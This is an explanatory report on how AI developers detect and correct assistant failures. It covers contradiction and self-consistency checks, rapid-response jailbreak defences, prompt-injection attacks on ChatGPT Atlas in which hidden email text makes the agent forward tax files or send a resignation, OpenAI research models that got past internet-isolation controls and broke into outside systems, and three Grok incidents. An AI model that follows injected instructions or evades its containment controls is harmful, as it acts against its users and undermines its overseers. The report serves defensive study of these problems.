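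In a test with 500 conversations, half of which contained a contradiction, VISTA with GPT-5 as its checker caught 15% of the contradictions when working from a list of claims. It caught 86% when the checker was also given the full conversation. A list of claims loses context that is clear from the conversation. For example, if one claim says the assistant's brother lives in the city and another says he lives elsewhere, the claims could be about two brothers, but the conversation makes clear that there is only one.

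Even with the full conversation, GPT-5 wrongly flagged about 14% of the consistent conversations. It did slightly better when asked directly to look for a contradiction, without splitting anything into claims. The same direct question didn't work with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, which flagged 94% of the contradictory conversations and about 88% of the consistent ones. VISTA takes between ten seconds and three minutes per conversation, so it is better suited to reviewing logs than to blocking answers.

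Some contradictions are legitimate. If a customer changes a one-way booking to a return, the assistant's answers should change too. *SKG-Eval* (2026) describes a method that, before comparing turns, removes facts the user has deliberately revised. Other contradictions are easy to miss because only a qualifier changes. *RankJudge* (2026) describes how to generate test conversations with such contradictions, in which "primary factor" might later become "one of several factors". In an airline's tests, "refundable" could become "refundable in most cases".

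### Asking the same question again

A *self-consistency check* asks the assistant the same question several times and measures how much the answers differ. The usual method groups answers with the same meaning and calculates the *semantic entropy*,

*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ,

where *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*. If eight of ten runs say that past travellers can apply and two say that they can't, *H* is 0.50. If all ten agree, it is zero. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends splitting long answers into single facts first. Otherwise, disagreement about the deadline would be mixed up with disagreement about who qualifies.

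The check needs no documents, but it misses errors that the model repeats. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, studied open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on factual questions. They collected wrong answers to which the models had assigned a probability of at least 95%, then asked each question ten more times. In 68% of cases, the model kept repeating the same false answer. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 for models without chat training, but only 0.51, barely better than guessing, for models with it. Commercial assistants also have chat training, but these results may not apply to much larger models.

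Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. If the replies were scripted, asking the same question ten times would have produced the same mistake each time. Checking the answer against the airline's policy page would have caught the mistake whether or not the replies were scripted. For scripted replies, the airline could have run that check once, before any customer saw them.

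Resampling also takes a lot of compute. *BEACON* (2026) describes a detector that runs the assistant's model 28 to 30 times for each question. One of those runs rewords the question, which can expose errors that repeating the same wording misses.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the wording of questions about facts and mathematics affects the answers of 13 models. A model paraphrased the questions, and the researchers discarded any paraphrase that copied too much of the original wording or failed either of two automated checks for a change in meaning. People who reviewed about 1,250 pairs of questions and paraphrases agreed that the two meant the same thing in 92% to 98% of cases.

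Rewording usually changed a model's average accuracy by less than five percentage points, but it changed many individual answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, GPT-4.1's average fell by less than three points, but its verdicts were mixed for 21% of the questions. For some models and question sets, the figure reached 47%. The researchers turned off random word choice, but Larsen found that verdicts can vary even then, so wording may not explain every change. Larger models were generally more consistent.

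When an assistant searches documents, the wording of a question also affects which documents it finds. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) measures the overlap between two wordings as the number of documents both retrieve, divided by the number that either retrieves. If each wording retrieves five documents and three are the same, the overlap is 3/7, or 43%. Across six sets of questions, the average overlap was between 27% and 52%. A judge model rated the agreement between answers at 48–78%, and at 68–89% when every wording got the same documents.

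The airline could run the same comparison in its nightly test suite, where the extra runs would not delay customers. If "bereavement refund" and "discount for a funeral I've been to" produce different answers, engineers can rerun both questions, giving the chatbot the same policy page each time. If the answers then agree, the search caused the difference, and rewriting the system prompt probably won't help.

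## From one discovered attack to a deployed defence: RapidResponseBench and ChatGPT Atlas

Correcting the Air Canada chatbot's answer would have ended the problem, since no customer wants to be misled. But people who deliberately get around an assistant's rules can share their method, and they try another wording when the developer blocks one. The developer therefore has to stop both the attack it has seen and the altered versions likely to follow.

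In *Rapid Response* (November 2024), Peng, Michael and colleagues turned this into a research problem. They were pessimistic about permanent defences because attackers had publicly broken even strong ones within hours of release, and a decade of work on similar attacks against image-recognition systems had made little progress. The paper therefore proposed watching for new attacks and adapting as soon as one appears. Its benchmark, RapidResponseBench, tests how much a defence can learn from one or a few examples.

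### One example and a thousand variants

The benchmark uses six known attack strategies. Some disguise a forbidden request as a harmless task or write it in code, some lead up to it over several messages, and others try to persuade the model that different rules apply.

For each strategy, the researchers built three sets of attacks. The defence learns from examples in the first set. The second set tests it on new attacks that use the same strategy, and the third tests it on an altered version of the strategy, such as one with a different code. Each set covers 100 forbidden requests, and no request appears in more than one set, so the defence can't do well just by memorising requests.

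One example is very little to train on, so the researchers had a language model write more, a step they call *proliferation*. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, reads a successful attack, summarises its strategy and writes a new attack that applies it to a different request. It makes 1,000 attempts per strategy, spread evenly over different harmful requests. If the pharmacy did this with its customer's complaint, one variant might come from a supposed vet asking about a different medicine. The pharmacy also uses variants as tests, but it would have to keep those separate from the training variants, because a filter's score on its own training examples is a poor measure of how well it detects new attacks.

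Some variants fail. In one, the model was supposed to write a request for help making a bomb but instead wrote a question about how to build a device that warns the neighbourhood of an emergency. A filter trained on many such mistakes could learn to block harmless requests.

### Five ways to use the variants

Peng and colleagues compared five defences, all of which learn from the observed attacks, their variants and a collection of harmless queries.

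| Defence | How it uses the attacks | Performance on altered attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned filter | Trains a scanner further on attacks and harmless queries | The best of the five |
| Text patterns | A language model writes search patterns that match the attacks | Much worse than on the original strategies |
| Embedding classifier | Turns each prompt into a list of numbers and learns to separate attacks from harmless queries | Much worse than on the original strategies |
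| Filter with examples | Shows the scanner the five known attacks most similar to the new prompt | A smaller loss |
| Added reminder | Adds text to the user's prompt reminding the assistant of its principles | Sometimes better than on the original strategies |

The scanner was Llama Guard 2, an open-weight model from Meta that reads the user's message before the assistant does. It protected three assistants in turn: GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. One attack strategy never worked on GPT-4o, so the researchers excluded that pairing, leaving 17 pairings of strategy and assistant.

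They fine-tuned the scanner with one pass over 5,000 to 6,000 attacks and variants, plus an equal number of harmless queries. They then adjusted its threshold to keep the refusal rate on the training data unchanged. Without this step, a filter could appear to improve simply by blocking more of everything.

### How much one example helped

Given one example of each strategy, the fine-tuned filter cut the average attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on new attacks that used the same strategies, and by a factor of more than 15 on attacks that used altered versions of them.

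The 240-fold figure is less precise than it looks. If each of the 17 pairings contributed 100 attacks, the first test had 1,700. Even if all of them had succeeded at the start, a 240-fold reduction would leave about seven, so a few more successes would have changed the figure substantially. The 15-fold figure can rest on many more successes, and it is more relevant to attackers who adapt.

The variants account for much of the improvement. When the researchers trained the filter on only the single examples, repeated to make a data set of the same size, attacks succeeded 12% of the time across both test sets. With 1,000 attempts at variants per strategy, the rate fell to about 1.3%. Using a more capable model to write the variants helped less. Going from the weakest model to the strongest cut the success rate by about 40%, and the improvement was uneven.

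Text patterns did well on the original strategies, with more than a 15-fold reduction from one example. They did much worse on altered attacks because a pattern matches particular characters and words. If the pharmacy blocks messages that contain "I am a nurse" and "maximum dose", a customer can write "I work on a ward" and ask for "the most I can give". A trained model is more likely to recognise that both messages use a claim of expertise to get a higher dose. The altered attacks in the benchmark changed the surface details that patterns depend on, for example by switching from one code to another.

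A pattern is still quick to write and easy to inspect, so it can be a useful mitigation while a better filter is being trained. But false positives can add up in a large collection, because the defence in the study blocks a message if any pattern matches. If 5,000 patterns each wrongly matched a different one in every million harmless messages, together they would block 0.5% of harmless traffic.

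### What happened to harmless requests

Peng and colleagues measured over-refusal on queries from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. All five defences refused more of these queries than the original system, though the researchers consider the increase acceptable. The fine-tuned filter had the smallest increase.

That result probably overstates how well the filter works. Its training data included other WildChat queries, which Llama Guard 2 had probably not been trained on, so Peng and colleagues think part of the benefit came from adapting to WildChat. The queries had also passed through two tools that remove inappropriate content. Those tools probably removed many of the harmless messages that a filter is most likely to block by mistake, such as a worried parent's question about an overdose.

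This problem would be severe for the pharmacy. If it trained a filter on 1,000 variants of the supposed nurse's request, and its harmless examples included no requests from nurses, the filter might learn to block requests from real nurses too.

### Noticing the first attack

The experiment assumes that the developer can recognise a successful attack, but only after the assistant has answered. This is plausible when the check is too slow or expensive to run live, as human review usually is. The researchers used a classifier based on Llama 3 70B to judge which attacks had succeeded, and treated its verdicts as correct. On a live service, an attack that the later check misses cannot be used to improve the filter.

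A defence that learns from one example therefore needs someone to notice an attack first. If reviewers read a random 1% of conversations, an average of 100 attacks will succeed before they see one. Rewarding people who report attacks can shorten the wait, and so can a scanner that chooses which conversations to review.

RapidResponseBench also counts examples instead of measuring time, and Peng and colleagues don't report how long it took to write the variants, train the filter or test it. Training on about 12,000 short messages probably takes hours rather than weeks, but a company also has to confirm that the attack is real, check the new filter for over-refusal and release it.

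As with the pharmacy's dosing fault, faster detection would usually help more than a faster fix. If an attack succeeds 200 times a day, deploying a filter in an hour instead of a day prevents about 190 successes, while noticing the attack after one day instead of seven prevents 1,200. Once the filter is running, the original strategy would succeed less than once a day, and altered versions up to 13 times a day.

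Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this approach may be inadequate if a single answer can do great harm. For that reason, Anthropic's live classifiers for weapons-related conversations are meant to block even the first harmful answer. Rapid response is better suited to misuse that takes many exchanges, or to attacks that people test on minor rules before using them for something dangerous.

### Later tests of the approach

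A deployed filter has to learn one attack after another without forgetting the earlier ones. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a filter that treats unfamiliar-looking prompts as possible new attacks and learns from them. In one test, its developers updated the same filter on ten attacks in sequence. In one version, training on each attack stopped once the filter blocked 95% of examples, and in the other it continued through all the available prompts. The developers conclude that the filter adapts to new attacks and remembers old ones. However, they scored each update on the attack the filter had just learned, and that score alone doesn't show whether the filter still blocks earlier ones. To check that, a company would need a regression suite that reruns every earlier attack after each update.

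*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), which describes a filter that learns from failures in live traffic, points out that harmful messages resembling ordinary traffic may never trigger an update in AdaptiveGuard. It raises a similar objection to Lattice, which uses a separate classifier to find what its filter misses. If the classifier misses an attack too, the filter never learns from it. The same limit applies to the checking that Peng and colleagues assume. The paper's own system finds failures with what its developers call minimal human confirmation, which should save time. But if a mistaken example gets through, the system may train on it before anyone notices.

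Peng and colleagues warned that attackers who knew how a defence adapts might exploit that process. *Rapid Poison* (2026) concerns such attacks, known as poisoning, against rapid response.

A company can look for new attacks before they reach its own users. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a defence that searches for new attack data sets and research papers on a schedule, such as weekly or monthly, and adds what it finds to its stored knowledge. A weekly search could leave a published attack unaddressed for up to seven days, and it can't find attacks that haven't been published.

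According to *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), published attacks take weeks or months to reach test collections because people have to turn them into working tests by hand. The paper's automated system did this early step for 30 attacks in an average of 28.2 minutes each. The reproduced attacks' success rates differed from the published ones by an average of 0.26 percentage points, although overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in such an average. A developer can therefore run a test the same day, but still has to build and release a defence.

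The models in the 2024 experiment are also old, and results for newer ones vary widely. In October 2026, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reported that adversarial prompts raised the average share of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65%. For three models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, the adversarial versions produced fewer unsafe responses than the plain requests. Perhaps those models have learned to recognise well-known attack techniques. If so, a benchmark of old attacks may overstate how useful a defence would be against attacks that currently work.

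### Attacks that arrive through a web page

ChatGPT Atlas is a web browser that OpenAI launched in October 2025. In its agent mode, the model reads pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf. This exposes it to *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a calendar invitation. The agent may then follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's.

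In a hypothetical example from OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a user asks the agent to summarise unread emails. One email contains instructions to forward tax documents to an outside address, and the agent obeys. The user's request was harmless, so the input filters in RapidResponseBench would not flag it. A filter could also check the email, but an agent may open hundreds of pages and messages in a day, and many legitimate ones contain instructions.

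Within days of Atlas's launch, Fortune (2025) reported that several people had posted examples of successful injections. OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, said the company had built rapid response systems to detect and block attack campaigns. In December, Fortune (2025) reported a warning from Brave, a rival browser company, that every AI-powered browser is vulnerable to such attacks.

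### An attacker that learns from its failures

In December 2025, OpenAI described how it searches for injections before outsiders use them. It used reinforcement learning to train a language model as the attacker, rewarding injections that succeeded.

Attacks rarely succeed at first when the goal is complicated. To make an agent send money, for example, an injection may have to influence it through dozens of steps. If one attempt in 1,000 works and the only feedback is pass or fail, the attacker learns nothing from the other 999.

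OpenAI therefore lets the attacker test injections in a simulator before submitting a final attempt. For each draft, the simulator runs the browser agent as if it had come across the text, then returns a full record of the agent's actions and reasoning. The attacker uses this record to see where the agent stopped following the injection, then revises the text and runs the simulation again, repeating the process several times. Outsiders can't see the agent's full reasoning, so OpenAI expects its own attacker to have an advantage over them.

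OpenAI says the attacker can lead an agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, and that it found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human testing or in outside reports. In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker places an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the email, follows its instructions and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive.

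This search is broader than proliferation, which produces more attacks like one already noticed. It also tests the defence harder, because the attacker changes its text in response to the agent, whereas the altered attacks in RapidResponseBench stayed the same whatever the filter did. But a simulator may differ from the live browser, as it did in OpenAI's replays of past conversations, so some attacks may work in only one of the two.

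### From a discovered attack to an update

When the attacker finds a new class of successful injection, OpenAI trains the browser agent against it, prioritising attacks that currently work. The training aims to make the agent ignore the injected instructions and continue with the user's task. By December 2025, OpenAI had released a model trained this way to all Atlas users.

Engineers also use records of successful attacks to improve the safeguards around the model, including monitoring and the safety instructions in its input. OpenAI says it can apply the same process to outsiders' attacks by imitating their methods and training against them.

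Training on attacks that currently succeed uses compute efficiently, but the agent may lose its resistance to older attacks, which is a reason to keep those attacks in a regression suite. The agent may also learn to resist one automated attacker's usual methods without becoming much safer against human attackers, so a separate attacker would be a fairer test.

An agent that has learned to distrust all instructions in emails would over-refuse if a user asked it to follow the instructions in a manager's email.

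Some protection doesn't depend on training. The agent is supposed to ask before it sends an email or completes a purchase, which would give the user in OpenAI's demonstration a chance to stop the resignation. A logged-out mode lets the agent browse without access to the user's accounts. OpenAI also recommends narrow requests, because an instruction to "take whatever action is needed" makes it easier for hidden text to influence the agent.

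### The missing numbers

OpenAI's December post gives no attack success rate from before or after the update. It also omits the number of attacks found, the time from discovering the new class of attack to releasing the new model, and any effect on ordinary tasks. Tech Digest reports that a spokesperson declined to say whether the changes had measurably reduced successful injections.

OpenAI said that the updated safeguards detected and blocked the resignation attack, but it would be surprising if an update aimed at one known attack had failed to stop it. The company's account is consistent with an update that cut the success rate from 20% to 10% or from 1% to 0.01%. If 10,000 agents read a malicious email, the first update would leave 1,000 victims and the second would leave one.

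The public dates don't give a repair time either. Atlas had been available for about two months when OpenAI published the post, but the company had been working on these defences since well before the launch and may have found the attack at any point in that period. If OpenAI fixed the fault before anyone exploited it, the correction time as defined here would be zero, which is the main attraction of looking for attacks in advance. But the lack of outside reports doesn't prove that nobody had used the attack.

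Outside testers could supply some of the missing figures. OpenAI says in an update on its partnership with CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, that the two worked together in July 2025 to find and fix security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, an earlier product that also acts for users. Testers could run the same private attacks before and after each Atlas update to show whether the training helped, without revealing how the attacks work.

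OpenAI doesn't expect to finish the job. It compares prompt injection to online scams and says it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

### Incident response in 2026

OpenAI has since published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which divides the response to a serious incident into detection and triage, then investigation and mitigation, and finally reporting to outsiders. The clearest examples of this process come from models inside the company.

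OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal trial of a model built for long tasks. The model failed in ways that the existing tests had not covered, so OpenAI paused access. It restored limited access only after turning the failures into new tests, improving the model's training and adding monitoring of whole sequences of actions. This is the same cycle as for Atlas, except that the first examples came from use of the model.

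In a more serious incident the same month, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet during a cybersecurity test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On September 16, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company tracks, investigates and discloses unwanted behaviour by its models. It came with six reports covering the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, write that the company was also introducing a new process for staff to report safety problems.

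Four days later, OpenAI's monitors caught another breach. During a training task that involved searching for information, a research model used a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. This sequence of events comes from a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

| Step | Timing |
|---|---|
| The monitoring system detects the behaviour | Within 15 minutes |
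| A person begins to review it | 3 minutes later |
| OpenAI stops the job | About 2.5 hours later |
| OpenAI investigates and adds two independent barriers | Training and evaluation of its most capable models paused until October 1 |

Detection took only a small part of the time before the job stopped, and nearly nine-tenths of that time passed after a person had begun looking. It's unclear how much of this went on deciding what to do and how much on doing it. The lasting repair took up to 11 days. OpenAI paused its most capable models in the meantime, so it lost research time but limited the risk of another breach.

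OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes a system called Control Room that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. The system also alerts security staff and pauses the job automatically if a research model reaches the internet. The automatic pause should save more time than the quick response to instructions, because people might take an hour to decide to halt a model.

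OpenAI investigates any breach of its safeguards, even one that caused no harm, and discloses the breach when it considers disclosure possible and appropriate. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that employees can nominate incidents for disclosure and disagreements go to the company's Safety Advisory Group. This makes it harder for one team to keep a failure quiet, but the company still makes the final decision.

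For released products, OpenAI relies partly on investigations after the fact. AI agents and human reviewers look for people who use its models for purposes such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and they can combine evidence from several accounts. They also look for misbehaviour by the models. This is close to the later checking that Peng and colleagues assumed in 2024.

An injection against Atlas would be harder to detect than the September breach. A research model in training has no legitimate reason to reach the internet, so a single connection is enough to raise an alarm. The Atlas agent is supposed to open web pages and send emails, and it does so from the victim's own account. A monitor therefore has to compare what the agent did with what the user asked for. In OpenAI's demonstration, only the user's request for an out-of-office reply showed that the agent should not have sent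 the resignation letter.

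## Three Grok incidents and how long each took to correct

OpenAI could give times for most steps of its response to the September breach. The record is less complete for Grok, the chat assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI. But it covers three serious failures in about eight months, enough to ask whether xAI got faster at correcting them.

People can use Grok through a private tab on Musk's social network X, through a separate app and website, or by mentioning @grok in a post, in which case the account replies publicly. All three failures were most visible on that account.

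### May 2025: an unreviewed prompt edit

At about 3:15 on the morning of May 14, 2025, someone changed @grok's system prompt. According to xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reprinted, the edit required Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and bypassed the company's usual review of prompt changes. Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about other subjects, including HBO's name changes, a baseball player's salary and a wrestling match, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

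Users noticed the fault, and it ended after a few hours, according to heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. xAI did not name the person responsible or explain how the edit got past review. Two researchers told 404 Media that the pattern of answers suggested a change to the system prompt. One of them, Guzdial, said a subtler change to the model itself would have affected only relevant questions and taken much longer to make.

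There had been a similar edit in February, when Grok briefly censored sources that accused Musk and President Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee's unapproved prompt change.

The day after the May incident, xAI promised three measures. It would publish its system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub so that the public could comment on every change, add checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, and set up a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers that its automated systems missed.

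### July 2025: old instructions return

PolitiFact reports that xAI edited the published prompt over the July 4 weekend. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) described new instructions to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. The article appeared early on July 8, Pacific time, about seven hours before xAI switched @grok off.

xAI traced the worst behaviour to a different change. At about 11 p.m. on July 7, an update to code that runs before the model began adding a set of old instructions to @grok's input. On July 8, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

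Staff saw bad answers that morning and ran experiments to find which instructions caused them. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reprints the three instructions they identified, which were not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone of the post, and to reply like a human. xAI concluded that these instructions made Grok reinforce hate speech already in the thread.

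xAI disabled @grok at about 3:13 p.m., 16 hours after the update. That evening, the Grok account announced "action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X" and credited X's users with helping to identify problems, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reports. xAI later deleted the old instructions and replayed the posts and threads that had triggered the bad answers, which amounts to a small regression suite built from the incident. It published its explanation late on July 11 but gave no time for the repair.

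The company said the cause was independent of the underlying model. But according to Maginative, Musk wrote on July 12 that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, and that too much "garbage" was coming in at the foundation model level. Both accounts could be right, because a model that has learned from a lot of extremist text might behave acceptably until an instruction tells it to match the tone of a neo-Nazi's post. If so, deleting the instruction removed the trigger without correcting the weakness in the model.

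Willison recorded two more faults that xAI had found in its new model, Grok 4, by July 15. When asked for its surname, Grok searched the web and found the MechaHitler meme. When asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said. xAI edited the prompt to correct both faults, and later added "even when asked" to one of the new instructions, presumably because the first wording hadn't been enough. Replaying the threads from July 8 could not have exposed the surname fault, because the incident had created the meme.

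### December 2025: a button for editing photos

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) gives the fullest account of the third failure. Users had been able to edit images through @grok since about April 2025, and reports of people using it to undress women in photographs date from that May. On December 23 and 24, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other people's. In the following days, users generated large numbers of sexualised images of real people, including children. X and xAI blamed "adversarial users" who got past the safeguards with innocuous-looking words.

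The companies say they learned of this on December 28 and immediately began searching for images to remove. xAI imposed the first technical restrictions on January 8, when it blocked such requests to @grok and stopped non-subscribers from generating images through the account. On January 14, it extended the block on sexualised images to Grok's private tab on X and to the separate app and website.

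The first restrictions left large gaps. Nolan (2026) reported on January 9 that Grok's image generation had been limited to paying subscribers, but TechSpot found that free users could still edit images on X's desktop site, in its app and in the separate Grok app. According to DW, X did not announce until January 14 that the Grok account would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing, even for subscribers. The same day, Musk asked X users whether anyone could break Grok's image moderation.

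The delay mattered because of the number of images involved. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images between December 29 and January 8, including more than 23,000 of children. The Canadian office takes no position on the exact number. If the estimate is roughly right, Grok produced about 270,000 such images a day after the companies knew about the problem and before the first block took full effect.

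The restrictions seemed to help. AI Forensics, another nonprofit, found people in minimal clothing in more than half of its sample from December 25 to January 1, and in close to 10% by January 13–14. That measure includes harmless swimwear, so it isn't a rate of abuse. X reported in March that violations had fallen by about half, but didn't give the original total.

The Canadian office still considered the matter unresolved on June 11, because the companies had not shown that their safeguards worked. The next day, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described a WIRED investigation that found such images still on the platform. xAI removed the ones WIRED had found. In July, British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to order permanent safeguards (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*).

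In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited a Reuters finding that Grok still produced sexualised images when users said the subjects had not consented. The article gives no date for Reuters' tests, so they may have been run months earlier.

### The times side by side

All clock times are Pacific.

| | May 2025 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
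|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | The system prompt | Code that added old instructions | A button for editing images |
| Change went live | May 14, about 3:15 a.m. | July 7, about 11 p.m. | December 23–24 |
| First bad output | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; similar images date from May 2025 |
| Who noticed | Users | Users and staff; order unknown | The companies, after public complaints |
| Company became aware | Unknown | Morning of July 8; exact time unknown | December 28 |
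| First measure against new bad outputs | Exact time unknown | July 8, about 3:13 p.m. | January 8 |
| Time from change to that measure | A few hours | 16 hours | 15 to 16 days |
| Time from awareness to that measure | Unknown | At least 3 hours | 11 days |
| Lasting fix | Time unknown | Reported July 11; exact time unknown | Not demonstrated by June 2026 |
| Recurrence | Similar unapproved edit in February; later repeat unknown | Related faults by July 15 | Continued reports in 2026 |

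### Changes that don't involve a new model

xAI describes testing each new version of its model twice before connecting it to @grok, first alone and then with the account's system prompt and tools, against the kinds of users found on X. It also says that it tests changes to @grok before release, but a new model is the only trigger it describes in detail. None of these three incidents began with one.

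A prompt edit doesn't change the model's parameters or version number, so it doesn't trigger a release gate that runs only for new versions. The edit can still reach all users within minutes, and they will then be using a combination of model and prompt that the earlier tests didn't cover.

Risk assessments can also overlook access routes. xAI did not assess the privacy risks of @grok separately because it regarded the account as another way to reach existing features. But @grok posts its images in public, and the Canadian office found that the harm occurred mainly there. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports to the EU mentions Grok as a risk.

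A gate on every configuration change would treat the model, prompt, surrounding code, filters and access routes as one version, so a change to any of them would trigger a check. Test suites are usually rerun for fewer kinds of change. The server could assemble the complete input for a few fixed posts, compare it with the approved text, and reject any unapproved difference. In May, this would have stopped the edit unless the person who made it could also disable the gate. In July, it would have shown reviewers the old instructions, which might not have been obvious from the code.

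The gate would then run behavioural tests. In May, ordinary questions about television or baseball would have been enough to expose the fault. If half the answers mentioned South Africa, five questions would have had a 97% chance of catching it.

A regression test for the July fault would have needed threads that already contained extremist posts, followed by a neutral question. Grok might well have passed a test that used only isolated polite messages. If it had echoed the hatred in only a few of the threads, the test would have needed many runs to catch the fault.

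Before the December release, the gate would have sent requests to undress a person in a photograph, in many wordings and through every route, using pictures of adults who had agreed to the test. It would also have needed to request harmless edits, such as replacing a background, to check for over-refusal. xAI already had filters, including some that looked for words such as "child", so Grok could have passed tests that used only obvious wording.

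Emergencies complicate this, because a prompt edit may also be the quickest way to limit the harm. xAI could let engineers restore an approved configuration immediately, and run a short set of tests on a new emergency edit first and the full suite afterwards. During the July incident, thezvi argued in *No, Grok, No* that xAI should test even innocuous-looking prompt changes before releasing them. He also doubted, before xAI disclosed the added instructions, that the visible prompt edit alone could have caused such behaviour.

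### What the May promises achieved

Publishing the prompts made xAI's edits easier to check. The Wall Street Journal's *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* used GitHub logs to report that, on the night of July 8, the company removed a recently added line about politically incorrect speech. But outsiders could not stop an edit, and a published prompt file may not show text that other code adds later.

The promised review may also have worked as intended in July and still failed to prevent the incident. xAI has described the July change as an update with unexpected effects, not as an unauthorised one. A reviewer can approve code that looks correct without knowing how the model will respond to the text the code adds.

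There is little evidence on whether the round-the-clock team helped. The July update went live at 11 p.m., when night cover should have been useful, but xAI says it observed the bad answers in the morning. The team may have missed earlier ones, or there may have been none. xAI's explanation mentions monitoring by technical staff and help from users, but not the new team. The company then added more monitoring and pre-release checks, but in December it still took four or five days after the button's release to become aware of the problem.

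Vergnolle cites a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. That may not be the same team, but keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time staff, so two or three people could not have done it alone.

### Whether correction got faster

Across the three Grok incidents, the time from the change to the first effective measure grew from a few hours to 16 hours and then to more than two weeks. In the third incident, most of the delay came after detection, whereas OpenAI spent longest recognising the fault before it rolled back GPT-4o.

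That doesn't show that xAI's process got worse. An engineer can undo a prompt edit by deleting a line, while an image filter has to distinguish abusive requests from legitimate ones across several products, with users trying to get around it. The companies themselves also reported most of the correction times. If the monitoring team ever caught a bad edit and reversed it within minutes, the public probably never heard about it, so public incidents are a poor sample for judging the team.

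xAI was also less willing to suspend image editing than it had been to suspend @grok in July, when it switched the account off on the day it noticed the problem. It could presumably have suspended image editing on December 28 while it built better safeguards, but it kept the feature running. X and xAI later rejected the Canadian office's recommendation to suspend Grok's image generator, saying their new measures made this unnecessary.

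They say that they never intended the tool to produce such images, that they are taking all reasonable steps, and that users are primarily responsible for what they generate. X cited the incident as evidence that its response protocol works. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada disagreed because the technical measures took more than ten days, and the dates support the regulator on that point.

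Canada's privacy commissioner said the safeguards should have been in place from the start, according to BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*. Vergnolle argues that xAI removed its guardrails, or never built them, for speed, edginess and market value. A timeline can't confirm that motive, only that the companies left the feature on.

Independent tests would give better evidence of whether the repair has lasted. When X announced its January restrictions, Ofcom (2026), the British online safety regulator, called them welcome but continued its investigation. Ofcom then planned an audit for February and March in which its researchers would test Grok on X from their own accounts, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on October 14, gives no results from the audit,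 and the case remains open. X and xAI have also promised the Canadian office quarterly reports with statistics on how well their safeguards work.

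## A measured evaluation programme for an AI job interviewer

The public still has little evidence that xAI's repair of Grok has lasted. A company can collect such evidence about its own assistant by having people score samples of its conversations, month after month. *Reliability of AI Agents*, an October working paper by Zhang and Esposito (2026), examines such a programme at micro1, a firm that recruits professionals for remote work such as training AI models. The firm's assistant, Zara, interviews job applicants by voice and video, and held roughly 32,000 to 91,000 interviews a week during the study.

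Esposito is chief economist at micro1, which sells evaluation and monitoring of AI agents to other companies, as its *Cortex for Enterprises* describes. A finding that evaluation improves agents would help those sales. The paper doesn't claim this, because its data can't show that evaluation improved Zara.

### What the reviewers scored

From March to August 2026, three reviewers watched 2,611 recordings of real interviews, in 14 batches about two weeks apart. They scored nine aspects of each, including conversation structure, latency (how long Zara takes to reply), interruptions and frozen video. Each aspect has a checklist, and the paper tracks the average share of items passed as its index. Reviewers also gave an overall impression from 1 to 10 and flagged *critical failures*, such as a dropped session or lost data. Zhang and Esposito combined these scores with a log of code changes and,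 from May, daily counts of support tickets.

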